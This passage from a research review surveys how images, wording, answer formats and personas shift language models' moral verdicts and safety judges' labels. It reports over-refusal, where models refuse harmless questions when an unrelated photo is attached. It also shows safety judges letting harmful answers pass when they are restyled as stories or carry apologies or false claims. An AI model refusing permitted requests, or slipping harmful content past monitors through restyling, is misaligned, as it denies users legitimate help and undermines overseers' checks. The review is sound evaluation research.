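Yang and colleagues suggest that images trigger something like fast intuition, but a more ordinary explanation is that many models do worse on all kinds of questions when the text is in a picture. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, gave seven models the same questions as text and as images of that text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models on school maths problems and a broad multiple-choice knowledge test.

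| Model | Maths, text | Maths, image | Knowledge, text | Knowledge, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 78.4 | 71.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 59.8 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1 | 94.9 | 78.3 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 92.3 | 90.9 |

Qwen3-VL-8B was also in the moral experiment, where pictures made it distinguish less between saving one life and saving five. It lost 63 points on school maths, so its trouble with numbers in pictures extends beyond moral questions.

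Sun and colleagues attribute most of the loss to missing reasoning. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 617 characters per maths answer when the question was text and only 32 when it was an image. This can't directly explain the moral results, because the models in those experiments had to answer yes or no in every mode. But when Qwen3-VL-8B first copied out a maths problem and then answered from its copy, its accuracy returned to 94.8 percent, which closely parallels the benefit of captions. The same procedure lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy to 68.2 percent, so it isn't a dependable fix.

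Models still answer some questions differently depending on whether they see them as text or as an image, even when they reason step by step and read the text perfectly. In *Same Content, Different Answers* (2025), van Sprang, Samson and colleagues asked 15 models each question as text, as an image and as a mixture of the two. On the questions that each model transcribed without error, GPT-5-mini gave the same answer in all three forms 90.7 percent of the time, GPT-4o-mini 71.3 percent and the weakest model 6.6 percent. None of these questions was a moral dilemma.

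The kind of picture also affects accuracy. In *TokenSwap* (2026), replacing one word in a question with a photograph of the thing it names lowered accuracy by 13.5 points, and replacing more words lowered it by about 20. Using pictures of the written words instead lowered accuracy much less. Sun and colleagues found that changing the font could change accuracy by up to 38 points, and that models answered questions about scientific articles better from images of the pages than from the extracted text. Results from video-game scenes may therefore not hold for photographs or scanned documents.

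Presenting a passage as an image does not always make it less influential. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave 13 models passages that contradicted answers the models had given from memory. On one set of questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the passage two and a half times as often when it came as an image than as text. The LLaVA models followed text more often. When the models received a text and an image that supported different answers, swapping their order reversed the overall preference of eight of the 13 models on that set. Lee and colleagues found no single factor that predicted which form a model would follow.

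There is good evidence that moving a dilemma into a picture can change a model's verdict, but little evidence that moral judgment is especially vulnerable. A direct test would be to ask models a factual question about each of Yang's scenes, such as which group is larger. If a model's answers to that question got worse by as much as its verdicts did, its problem would be with pictures rather than with moral judgment. The effect may also be smaller in newer models. The six models in Yang's study all date from 2024 or 2025, and GPT-5.2's performance on the maths and knowledge questions barely dropped.

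### Ticks, crosses and written claims

In *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 23 models 2,566 real images, each paired with a short text, and asked whether the behaviour was morally wrong. They then kept the case the same but added a tick or a cross to the bottom right corner of the image, or laid a sentence or two of writing over it.

The marks flipped 12 to 13 percent of verdicts on average, depending on whether the case concerned personal, interpersonal or societal morality. The writing flipped 23 to 27 percent. The flip rate for the marks varied widely between models and was below 1 percent for one small LLaVA model and about 25 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Larger models weren't reliably more stable, since the rate was about 8 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B and 23 percent for Qwen3-VL-30B. Liu and colleagues think the older LLaVA models are stable mainly because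 they make little use of the image, in which case their stability isn't evidence of good judgment.

Liu and colleagues don't report a noise floor, the rate at which verdicts change when the same test is rerun. It is probably close to zero, because they had each model give its single most likely answer, which should almost always be the same on an identical rerun. A more serious gap is that they had no neutral control, such as a grey circle in the same corner. Almost any change to an image could flip a verdict that was close to even, so we can't tell how many of the flips came from the meaning of a tick or a cross.

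It is also debatable whether these additions are irrelevant. Unlike a bad smell, a tick beside a photograph suggests that somebody approves of what it shows. That is some reason to change a verdict, though a weak one, since the model has no information about who added the tick or why.

The overlaid writing was much closer to an argument. Liu and colleagues had another model invent a time, place or culture in which the opposite verdict would be right. For the bicycle theft, the equivalent might be a claim that people in this town leave bicycles in their yards for anyone to take, which ought to change the verdict if true. A model that accepts such a claim without support may be gullible, but the claim is relevant to the case.

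Invented claims of the same kind flipped more verdicts, 41 to 45 percent, when they appeared in the question text than when they appeared in the image. This comparison does not support the idea that models are especially easy to sway through images.

### An unrelated picture beside a question

The best test of irrelevant images in these studies measured refusals rather than moral verdicts. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the fishy-smell experiment, tested ten open models. They mainly studied the internal basis of refusal, but first measured how often the models refused three kinds of question, each under eight image conditions. They matched each of 472 harmful requests with an image of a related harmful scene. They also paired these images with unrelated harmless questions, which models almost always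 answer when there is no image.

The table shows the percentage of the harmless questions that each model refused, as judged by GPT-4o. "Ordinary photo" means a random everyday photograph, and "harmful writing" means an image of a harmful request in plain type.

| Model | No image | Blank image | Ordinary photo | Harmful image | Harmful writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.5 | 4.9 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 32.1 |
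| Qwen3-VL-2B | 6.1 | 15.3 | 37.1 | 41.6 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0 | 5.3 | 17.7 | 25.4 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.1 | 0.9 | 8.8 | 24.8 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.4 | 3.1 | 10.8 | 17.5 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 2.7 | 3.1 | 10.8 | 17.5 | 10.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 3.0 | 3.3 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 19.4 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 2.4 | 4.3 | 7.1 | 8.4 | 18.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.8 | 4.9 | 19.2 | 17.4 | 32.1 |
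| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 11.7 |

The models refused 1 to 6 percent of the harmless questions without an image and 4 to 42 percent with a harmful image. Averaged over the ten models, the refusal rate was 2.6 percent with no image, 13.9 percent with an ordinary photo and 18.0 percent with a harmful image. About three-quarters of the increase therefore also occurred with an ordinary photo, so the increase is not strong evidence that disturbing pictures in particular make models more cautious.

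In five of the models, refusal rates differed by at most two points between the harmful image and the ordinary photo, a difference that chance could produce with 472 questions. The other five, all Qwen models, refused 4.5 to 16 points more often with harmful images than with ordinary photos. Qwen3-VL-32B had the largest gap, so larger size didn't prevent the effect. The two versions of Qwen3.5-9B, with and without reasoning before answering, refused equally often.

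It is unclear why an ordinary photograph would make a model refuse a harmless question, but the photograph may confuse the model. If someone asks when the French Revolution began and attaches a photograph of a bus, the model might reply that the picture doesn't contain that information. GPT-4o could count that reply as a refusal, even though it isn't evidence of how harmful the model judged the question to be. Blank images increased refusals much less, which fits this explanation because they give the model nothing to discuss.

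The models' responses to harmful requests were steadier. For seven of the ten, the refusal rate with the matching harmful image was within five percentage points of the rate with no image. Among the other three, refusals fell from 90.7 to 76.9 percent in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 79.2 to 67.8 percent in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, but rose from 85.6 to 95.6 percent in Qwen3-VL-2B. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B complied with a request it had refused without the image, it mentioned the image first about half the time.

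Those harmful images illustrate the request, so they aren't strictly irrelevant. Adding the ordinary photographs, which are irrelevant, changed the refusal rate for harmful requests by less than three points in eight of the ten models. The rate rose by 13.7 points in Qwen3-VL-2B and 5 points in Gemma-4-31B.

Li and colleagues kept only requests that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text, so this stability applies to clearly harmful requests. Shaw and colleagues found that distractors shifted judgments far more on ambiguous dilemmas than on clear ones, and responses to borderline requests might shift as easily.

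### When such a refusal is a mistake

A model that refuses a question shown with a harmful picture isn't always over-refusing, because the picture can determine whether an answer is safe, as in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark. For example, "How long does this take to make?" is no longer a harmless question when it accompanies a photograph of a homemade bomb.

The harmless questions in Li's experiment were unrelated to the pictures. The date of the French Revolution can't help anybody build a bomb, so refusing to give it protects no one, even if the person asking has bad intentions. A model could reasonably decline to discuss the photograph and still answer the question.

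Refusals are harder to classify as errors when a harmless request appears beside harmful writing, because the user has in effect sent a harmful request too. The best reply would decline the harmful request and answer the other, but some caution is excusable if the model can't tell which one the user wants answered. The refusal rates of 11 to 60 percent in that column are therefore weaker evidence of error than the rates for ordinary photographs, where nothing in the message is harmful.

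Li and colleagues also told the models to list the steps of the activity shown in a picture. This request depends entirely on the picture, so refusing is usually right when the picture is harmful. Refusal rates for harmful pictures ranged from 10 percent in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking to 93 percent in Qwen3.5-9B. GLM also had the lowest rate of over-refusal on the harmless questions, so a developer who looked only at over-refusal would have ranked it first.

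### Whether verdicts rest on the right evidence

The same problem arises with moral judgments, since a model that ignores every picture would also be unaffected by irrelevant ones. In *MM-SCALE*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether pictures affect verdicts when they should. They collected 8,444 computer-generated images and wrote or gathered a total of 21,977 possible actions, several for each image. Three people rated how acceptable each action was, from 1 to 5, and noted whether their rating depended on the words, the picture or both. The picture mattered for 82 percent of the actions.

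In one example, someone who feels overheated accepts an opened bottle of water from an older stranger. The picture shows a concerned adult in a public place in daylight, and the human raters considered the act neutral, though the words alone might suggest danger.

Park's team then took pairs of actions that shared a picture and whose average human ratings differed by at least one point. The six models they tested, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked the more acceptable action higher only 53 to 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. One human rater agreed with the other two raters' ordering 72 percent of the time, so human disagreement limits the possible score but doesn't account for the models' results. Every model scored at least 0.93 out of 1 on a standard measure of overall ranking, so that measure didn't reveal the problem.

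The models' explanations suggest one cause, which is that their verdicts often didn't depend on the picture. Park and colleagues had another model classify each explanation by the evidence the verdict depended on. In cases where people had said that the picture mattered, 54 to 79 percent of the explanations, depending on the model, relied on the words alone or on no clear evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest rate, though it almost never invented visual details. It could describe a picture accurately and then reach a verdict that didn't depend on it. These percentages are approximate, since human checkers agreed with the classifying model on only 71.5 percent of a sample.

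As a more direct check, Park and colleagues replaced the picture with a gray patch and asked for a new rating. The rating often stayed the same, even when the original explanation had seemed to depend on the picture. When an explanation depended on the words, removing the words changed the rating more often. The unchanged ratings mean that a model's mention of a picture is poor evidence that the picture affected its verdict. They don't prove that the model had ignored the picture, because it may have assumed a similar scene once the picture was gone.

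These results make the small effect of Shaw's emotional photographs harder to interpret. The photographs may have changed few moral choices because the models discounted them as irrelevant, or because the models gave little weight to any picture. Testing the same models with a relevant picture, such as one of the bicycle among the neighbour's rubbish, would help distinguish these explanations.

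## Effects of wording, layout and question format

Every moral question has a wording and an answer format, so a researcher can't remove them as she could remove a photograph. She can only vary them and see whether the verdict stays the same. For example, either the thief or a neutral narrator could describe the bicycle theft, and the possible answers could be "right" and "wrong" or "(A)" and "(B)".

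### Retelling the story

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested larger changes to the same 2,939 Reddit posts, as well as the trivial edits that had little effect beyond noise. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 11 versions of each post. Three versions contained a trivial edit, two retold the story, and six added a sentence that pushed towards a particular verdict, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B made 129,156 judgments of these versions. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or answer that more information was needed.

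| Change to the post | Verdicts flipped (%) |
|---|---|
| Change a trivial detail | 6.9 |
| Remove a sentence | 7.9 |
| Add an irrelevant sentence | 8.1 |
| Add a persuasive sentence (average of six kinds) | 10.8 |
| Retell in the first person, without Reddit terms | 21.3 |
| Retell in the third person | 27.3 |

The two retellings flipped 24.3 percent of verdicts on average, compared with 7.5 percent for the trivial edits. The flip rate for the retellings was well above the noise floor in every model, ranging from 17.2 percent for GPT-4.1 to 30.2 percent for Qwen.

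A first-person retelling of the Reddit posts flipped 21.3 percent of the models' verdicts, even though the posts were already in the first person and the retelling mainly removed Reddit's vocabulary. Switching to the third person added only six percentage points. This casts doubt on Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's conclusion that the models treat narrative perspective as morally significant.

The answer options also changed. Models judged the original posts using labels such as "You're the Asshole" and "Not the Asshole", but judged the retellings using labels for who was "at fault". These are different questions, since someone who forgets to lock a borrowed bicycle is at fault if it disappears, but few people would call him an asshole. A model could answer both sensibly and still be counted as flipping. The 24.3 percent is therefore the combined effect of narration, vocabulary and answer labels,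 and a test of narration alone would have to keep the labels the same.

### Why ambiguous cases move most

In one of the posts, the narrator's girlfriend asks for a cup of Earl Grey. Caffeine often makes her anxious, so the narrator tries to nudge her towards something else, and she feels judged. Three of the four models found no one at fault when the post ended with "Am I the asshole...?", but three blamed the narrator when it ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead. Across all the posts, this kind of confident sentence slightly increased the share of verdicts against the narrator, although it was supposed to help the narrator's case.

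To test whether such borderline cases are generally less stable, van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 of the original posts 15 times each and calculated how evenly each model's verdicts were spread:

NE = −(1 / log 5) × Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of runs that gave verdict k, one of five possible verdicts. The result, called normalized entropy, is 0 if all the runs agree and 1 if they divide equally among the five verdicts. A 14-to-1 split gives 0.15, and an 8-to-7 split gives 0.43. Depending on the model, the predicted chance that a rewrite would flip the verdict was 15 to 25 percent at a normalized entropy of 0.05 and 35 to 55 percent at 0.4.

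The same change in wording can affect verdicts more in close cases than in clear ones. Suppose it multiplies the odds of a "wrong" verdict by 1.5. If the probability of "wrong" starts at 45 percent, it rises to 55 percent, and "wrong" becomes the more likely verdict. If it starts at 2 percent, it rises only to 3 percent. This fits the finding by Shaw and colleagues that stories and pictures usually shifted judgments of ambiguous dilemmas more than judgments of clear ones.

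How often a verdict flipped also depended on its type. Verdicts that blamed only the other party flipped 8.9 percent of the time. "No one at fault" verdicts flipped several times as often, though the paper gives two different overall rates for them, 30.2 and 54.0 percent.

Instability in close cases is partly excusable, since either verdict may be defensible. But people are most likely to ask for advice about close cases, and a user cannot tell from one verdict that a slightly different wording would have produced the opposite one. In 58 percent of the flips in the experiment, the verdict changed on whether the narrator was to blame at all.

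### Changing the question

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied the format of the question while leaving the post alone. They used a sample of 1,200 original and rewritten posts and compared four formats:

- The model gives a verdict and then explains it.
- The model explains its view and then gives a verdict.
- The instructions go in the system prompt instead of the user's message.
- The model receives only the post, with no instructions, and a second model works out which verdict its reply amounts to.

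On the original posts in this sample, asking for the explanation before the verdict flipped 22.8 percent of verdicts, and moving the instructions to the system prompt flipped 22.5 percent. Moving the instructions flipped 39 percent of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11 percent of Claude's. The system prompt also described the answer options more briefly, so the wording changed along with the placement.

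The paper reports 67.6 percent agreement between the structured formats (those with instructions) across the whole sample, though its breakdown by model gives averages of 71 to 78 percent. It also reports that only 35.7 percent of model-case pairs received the same verdict "across all three protocols", a figure that appears to include the format without instructions. In the three structured formats alone, 59 to 68 percent of verdicts matched, depending on the model. Versions of Claude and DeepSeek that reason at length before answering did only one to three points better.

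Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that format affects verdicts more than any change to the story does. The evidence for this ranking is weaker than it looks, because they sampled equal numbers of four kinds of verdict. In the full collection, more than half the verdicts blamed the other party, and those are the most stable. The sample therefore has a larger share of less stable verdicts, which would raise both the flip rate for any change and the noise floor. A fair comparison would measure trivial edits, retellings and formats on the same posts.

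Removing the instructions had the largest effect, changing 55 percent of verdicts, but many of these changes may be classification errors. The model that sorted the free-form replies into five verdicts agreed with human readers only about half the time, and it too often classified replies as containing no verdict. The share of verdicts that put all the blame on the narrator fell from 38.2 percent with instructions to 9.2 percent without them. This result is more credible, because the sorting model was much better at identifying whether a reply blamed the narrator. People who ask a chatbot for advice rarely supply a list of verdicts, so a test that supplies one may greatly overstate how often the model blames the narrator in ordinary use.

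### Labels and order

The labels given to answer options can affect a model's moral judgments. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined Kazuhiro Takemoto's study of what models prefer when a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must kill one of two groups. Takemoto had labelled the options "Case 1" and "Case 2". When Oh and Demberg changed these labels to "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all of Llama 2's apparent moral preferences reversed.

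A flaw in how the earlier study generated its dilemmas made Llama 2's preferences seem to reverse when the labels changed. When the two groups differed in size, the option that favoured the larger group was "Case 1" three times as often as "Case 2", so a model that always answered "Case 1" would seem to prefer saving more lives. Llama 2 leaned towards "Case 1" under the old labels and almost always chose "(B)" under the new ones, but its answers hardly depended on the content of the cases.

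Oh and Demberg then generated balanced dilemmas and made several small changes to the prompt. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed.

| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the options "(A)" and "(B)" | 53 | 38 | 36 | 20 |
| Swap the order of the two cases | 52 | 78 | 43 | 19 |
| Swap the labels but not the cases | 65 | 10 | 39 | 37 |
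| Separate the sections with double bars | 25 | 12 | 28 | 11 |
| Turn the last instruction into a question | 69 | 9 | 30 | 11 |

Mistral seems to have chosen mostly by position, since swapping the order of the cases usually changed its answers but swapping only the labels rarely did. Llama 3.1 70B was the most consistent model overall, but swapping the labels still changed more than a third of its answers.

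Oh and Demberg used settings that allowed some randomness, but they don't report how often answers changed when they reran the same prompt. For Llama 3.1 70B, two kinds of separator and the added question mark each changed about 11 percent of answers. That these different edits had nearly the same effect suggests that much of the 11 percent is random variation. The larger effects of labels and order are harder to explain by random variation.

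When the scenarios involved no conflict between values, the models stayed accurate regardless of format. This again suggests that format matters most when the case has no clear answer. However, the models are old, and Oh and Demberg ran these format tests only on open models.

A preference for one answer word can have a similar effect. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Llama tended to answer "no" more often than "yes" to moral dilemmas. If one person asks whether the man should keep the bicycle money and another asks whether he should give it back, such a model might answer "no" to both, giving them opposite advice.

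### Flips and probability shifts

Adding a sentence about the weather or another trivial matter flipped 8.1 percent of verdicts, about as many as noise would. Shaw and colleagues found that emotional stories moved probabilities by 10 to 21 percentage points in ambiguous dilemmas and by up to 28 points on posts from the same Reddit forum. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the first counts changed verdicts and the second measures shifts in probability.

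A 20-point shift in the probability that a model blames the narrator, from 90 to 70 percent, doesn't flip the model's verdict, but a two-point shift from 51 to 49 percent does.

The way a model picks its answers can widen the difference between clear and close cases. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva sampled answers at a "temperature" of 0.4, a setting that makes likely answers even more likely. It raises each probability to the power of 1/0.4, or 2.5, and then rescales the results to add up to one. With two possible verdicts, a fall from 90 to 70 percent becomes a fall from 99.6 to 89 percent, so the 20-point shift shrinks to about 10 points in the model's answers. Shifts near the middle grow instead, and a fall from 55 to 45 percent becomes a fall from 62 to 38.

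The difference in measurement probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the added material also differed greatly. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva inserted one short, neutral sentence into a post of at least 1,000 characters. Shaw's team put a whole story before each case, and three of their four main models were much smaller than any that Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested. Emotion may not be the most important difference, since neutral stories changed judgments of the ambiguous dilemmas nearly as much as emotional ones. Researchers could settle this by adding both the weather sentence and the emotional stories to the same posts and recording verdicts and probabilities for each.

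The flip rate matters more to a user who receives a single verdict. Probability shifts are better for detecting an influence that has changed few verdicts but could change more in closer cases.

### The style of an answer and its safety verdict

Wording can also affect harm assessments. Developers often use a safety judge, a model that labels other models' outputs as safe or unsafe, because people can't read every output. Under the invariance test, if two answers contain the same dangerous information, the judge should label both unsafe, even if one is a list and the other a story.

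In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 answers, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as bullet points, as formal news and as a story. A person labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels matched at least 99 percent of the time. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers that four safety judges passed as safe.

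| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12 | 14 | 24 | 36 |
| ShieldGemma | 50 | 48 | 52 | 70 |
| WildGuard | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The storytelling style raised the miss rate by 24 points for HarmBench and 20 for ShieldGemma. WildGuard's miss rate rose by 10 points based on the figures in the paper's table, but by 12 according to its text. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer harmful stories but wrongly flagged more harmless ones.

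Bullet points improved every judge's overall accuracy, but only by one or two answers in 100, which could be chance. WildGuard's rise is also small, at five of the 50 harmful answers. The results for HarmBench and ShieldGemma, at 12 and 10 answers, are more convincing.

### Apologies and longer answers

Some judges compare two answers and pick the safer one. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 language models in this role on 2,303 pairs of answers about subjects such as self-harm and misinformation. In one test, the judge compared an answer with a copy that had an apologetic opening or longer wording, so the correct response was a tie. In the other, it compared answers from two models after the researchers had changed all of one model's answers.

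The table shows results for six of the judges. For copies, each figure is the percentage of comparisons the changed answer won minus the percentage it lost. For real pairs, it is the change in a model's win rate, in percentage points.

| Judge | Apology, copies | Apology, real pairs | Longer, copies | Longer, real pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | −25 | −1 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | −14 | −1 |
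| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −12 | −1 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | +8 | 0 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | +8 | −1 |

The apology had a much larger effect on copies because nothing else distinguished the two answers, so even a slight preference could decide every comparison. Real answers also differ in content, which usually matters more, but an apology still raised a model's win rate by at least 10 points with five of the 11 judges. Rerunning the comparisons changed win rates by less than one point, so noise can't explain this increase.

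Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that longer wording barely affected how model judges chose between real pairs of answers, although such judges are commonly believed to favour long answers. They tried to keep the meaning the same, whereas the longer answers in earlier studies often also contained more information. The order of the two answers mattered more than their length, shifting the win rate by up to 29 points, but researchers can cancel most of that effect by running each pair in both orders.

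Judges that agreed more with human raters weren't reliably less sensitive to these changes. If most of the safe answers in a test contain apologies, for example, a judge can agree with human raters just by treating apologies as a sign of safety.

### Tone and new claims

Rewriting an answer can change its content. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, avoided this by leaving each answer unchanged and adding fixed text before or after it. They tested eight judges on 300 harmful answers and 300 refusals, and separated additions that changed only the tone, such as a moralizing comment, from those that made a new claim.

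The tone-only additions flipped 2.1 percent of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7 percent of Llama Guard 4's, compared with noise floors of 0.5 and 0.3 percent, respectively. They flipped at most 0.6 percent of the other language-model judges' correct verdicts.

These rates count only verdicts that went from right to wrong, and some went from wrong to right. One addition made GPT-4o-mini pass 14 harmful answers that it had caught before, but also made it catch five that it had missed. The effect of tone alone is small. After correction for the number of tests, no tone-only addition made any judge significantly more likely to pass harmful answers. A moralizing comment led Llama Guard 4 to catch 16 harmful answers that it had missed, without missing any that it had caught before.

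Additions that made a new claim had larger effects on the same two judges, flipping 6.2 and 5.3 percent of correct verdicts on average. The most effective one flipped about a fifth of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts on harmful answers. Most of these errors recurred when the team reran the judge, so averaging over repeated runs wouldn't remove them. But the flip rate for another judge, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, never exceeded its noise floor. GPT-4o-mini was also much harder to mislead under stricter grading instructions.

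It is debatable whether these larger effects are about style. Accepting a false claim about an answer is a different fault from being swayed by tone. The apology in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's experiment also made a claim about the answer, so its effect may not be purely one of tone either. In both cases, though, the harmful content was still in the text being judged.

### What this does to published safety scores

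A typical safety score is the percentage of harmful requests that a model answers with harmful content, according to a judge. If u is the true share of harmful answers, m is the share of those that the judge misses, and f is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, then

reported score = u(1 − m) + (1 − u)f.

Suppose two models each give harmful answers to 40 of 100 requests, but one writes plainly and the other writes its answers as stories. With HarmBench's error rates from the experiment by Eiras and colleagues, the plain model's reported harm score is 0.40 × 0.88 + 0.60 × 0.22, or 48 percent, and the story-writing model's is 0.40 × 0.64 + 0.60 × 0.14, or 34 percent. The story-writing model looks much safer even though both are equally harmful.

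The same error could make a new version of a model look safer than the old one when only its style has changed. If every model wrote in the same style, the judge's errors would distort a ranking less, although the scores would still be wrong. Comparing results between papers is also difficult because different judges are sensitive to different things. When a developer uses the same kind of judge to filter outputs, a harmful answer that the judge misses reaches a user.

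Different AI judges also disagree about what counts as safe. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models rate answers to questions about violence and crime, and to requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance. The judges' safety ratings matched 74 percent of the time on the English advice answers, but ratings can often match by chance when judges call most answers safe. For example, two judges that each call 99 percent of answers safe at random will agree 98 percent of the time. On a measure that corrects for this, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the judges scored −0.04 on advice and 0.60 on violence and crime.

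Part of the disagreement was about standards, since Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe because it thought a model shouldn't give it. Style also had some influence, as Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety ratings matched only 78 percent of the time when the researchers reworded the advice. But some rewordings made a recommendation stronger or weaker, which could reasonably affect whether it was safe.

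Zhou and colleagues tried to rank four older models by safety and found that different judges put different models first. For most judges, the ranking was unstable even without any added text, because the answers came from successful attacks and nearly all the models had scores above 93 percent. Adding text also changed some rankings, but the team couldn't distinguish those changes from chance. They recommend that anyone who publishes a safety score also restyle the answers, rerun the judge and report how many verdicts flip.

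## Effects of personas and descriptions of the user

A user could ask about the bicycle theft after telling a model to answer as a retired police officer, or after mentioning that she is one. The model might judge the thief more harshly in both conversations, but for different reasons. In the first, it may just be following the instruction to play the officer. In the second, the harsher verdict may reflect a guess about what the user would like to hear, a stereotype about the police, or random variation that any extra text might cause.

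The user's career gives no reason to judge the theft more harshly, so the invariance test applies directly. An assigned persona is harder to call irrelevant, because assigning one amounts to instructing the model to judge as someone else would. Persona experiments are still useful because they show how far a model's verdicts can move and whether the usual measures detect the change.

### Consistency within a persona and differences between personas

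Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, had 15 models play 100 characters, each from a short written description. Each model answered the 30 items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire ten times as each character. The questionnaire covers harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. For each item, the models rated from 0 to 5 either how relevant a consideration is to right and wrong or how much they agreed with a moral statement, so the answers concern general values rather than particular acts.

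Let u(p, q) be the standard deviation of the ten ratings that persona p gives to question q, and let s(q) be the standard deviation of the personas' average ratings for question q. The team then calculates two scores:

R = 1 / (average of u(p, q) over all personas and questions)

S = average of s(q) over all questions

R is called robustness and S susceptibility. (To get a margin of error for S, the team calculates it in equal groups of personas and averages the results.)

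Suppose a farmer persona rates one item 4, 4, 4 and 5, and a lawyer persona rates it 2, 2, 2 and 1. Each set of ratings has a standard deviation of 0.5, so R is 1/0.5, or 2. The two averages are 4.25 and 1.75, and S is their standard deviation, 1.77. If the farmer always answered 4 and the lawyer always answered 2, S would be 1.41 and R would be infinite.

The table shows the scores of eight of the models.

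| Model | Robustness (R) | Susceptibility (S) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.0 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.7 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.9 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 1.04 |
| Grok 4 | 3.3 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.70 |

The gap in robustness looks enormous partly because R is the inverse of the average variation within a persona. In points on the rating scale, that variation was 0.009 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.31 for DeepSeek V3. If one rating in ten differs from the rest by one point, the standard deviation is 0.32. DeepSeek V3's ratings therefore varied about as much as if this happened for every combination of persona and item, and Claude's as if it happened for 3 percent of combinations.

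A model can have a high R and still change its answers to suit a persona. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answers between characters about as much as other models did, but it gave the same answer nearly every time it played the same character. Its ratings therefore varied about 80 times as much between characters as within one. Across models, the average rating of the purity items was 4.4 when they played one character, 1.0 when they played another, and 1.95 when they had no persona.

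R also depends on the temperature setting. At a temperature of zero, a model always gives its most likely rating, so its R would be infinite regardless of its values.

### Which stage of training is responsible

Costa and colleagues infer that susceptibility comes mainly from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and robustness from post-training, in which a company turns that model into an assistant. Robustness differed greatly between companies and showed no consistent relation to model size. Model family accounted for 96 percent of the variation in the logarithm of R, whereas sorting the models into six families at random would account for about 36 percent. Susceptibility varied little, and the main thing models from different companies share is the text they learned from.

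The inference about robustness is plausible, but models in a family usually share much of both their pre-training and their post-training, so a difference between families doesn't show which of the two caused it. The argument about susceptibility is weaker. All the models played the same 100 characters on the same six-point scale, and any model that understood the descriptions might produce a similar spread, whether it learned to do so in pre-training or post-training. The narrow range of susceptibility (S) may therefore reflect the choice of characters more than training.

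Costa and Vicente (2026) provide a partial test in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. They further trained four finished models on either secure or insecure computer code. Training on insecure code is known to make models misbehave in unrelated conversations. In this study, it reduced R by 75 percent on average, but training on secure code also reduced R by 60 percent, so even harmless later training can make a model much less consistent.

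Training on insecure code also raised S by 70 percent on average, which shows that susceptibility can change after pre-training. Part of the rise probably comes from more extreme answers, since the share of GPT-4o's ratings that were 0 or 5 rose from 19 to 73 percent. Other training data had smaller effects. In two Qwen models, bad medical, financial and sports advice raised S by 4 to 16 percent, while good medical advice lowered it by 2 and 13 percent. Susceptibility therefore seems harder to change than robustness, which fits the original inference. A more direct test would compare the same model before and after its company's own post-training.

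### Personas and blame

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, chose 131 relationship dilemmas from the "Am I the Asshole" forum on which human raters had divided evenly. (They are a different team from the one that added ticks and crosses to images.) Four models judged the dilemmas while playing 500 personas, each with an age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. The models rated blame from 1 (strongly on the person who wrote the post) to 5 (strongly on the others).

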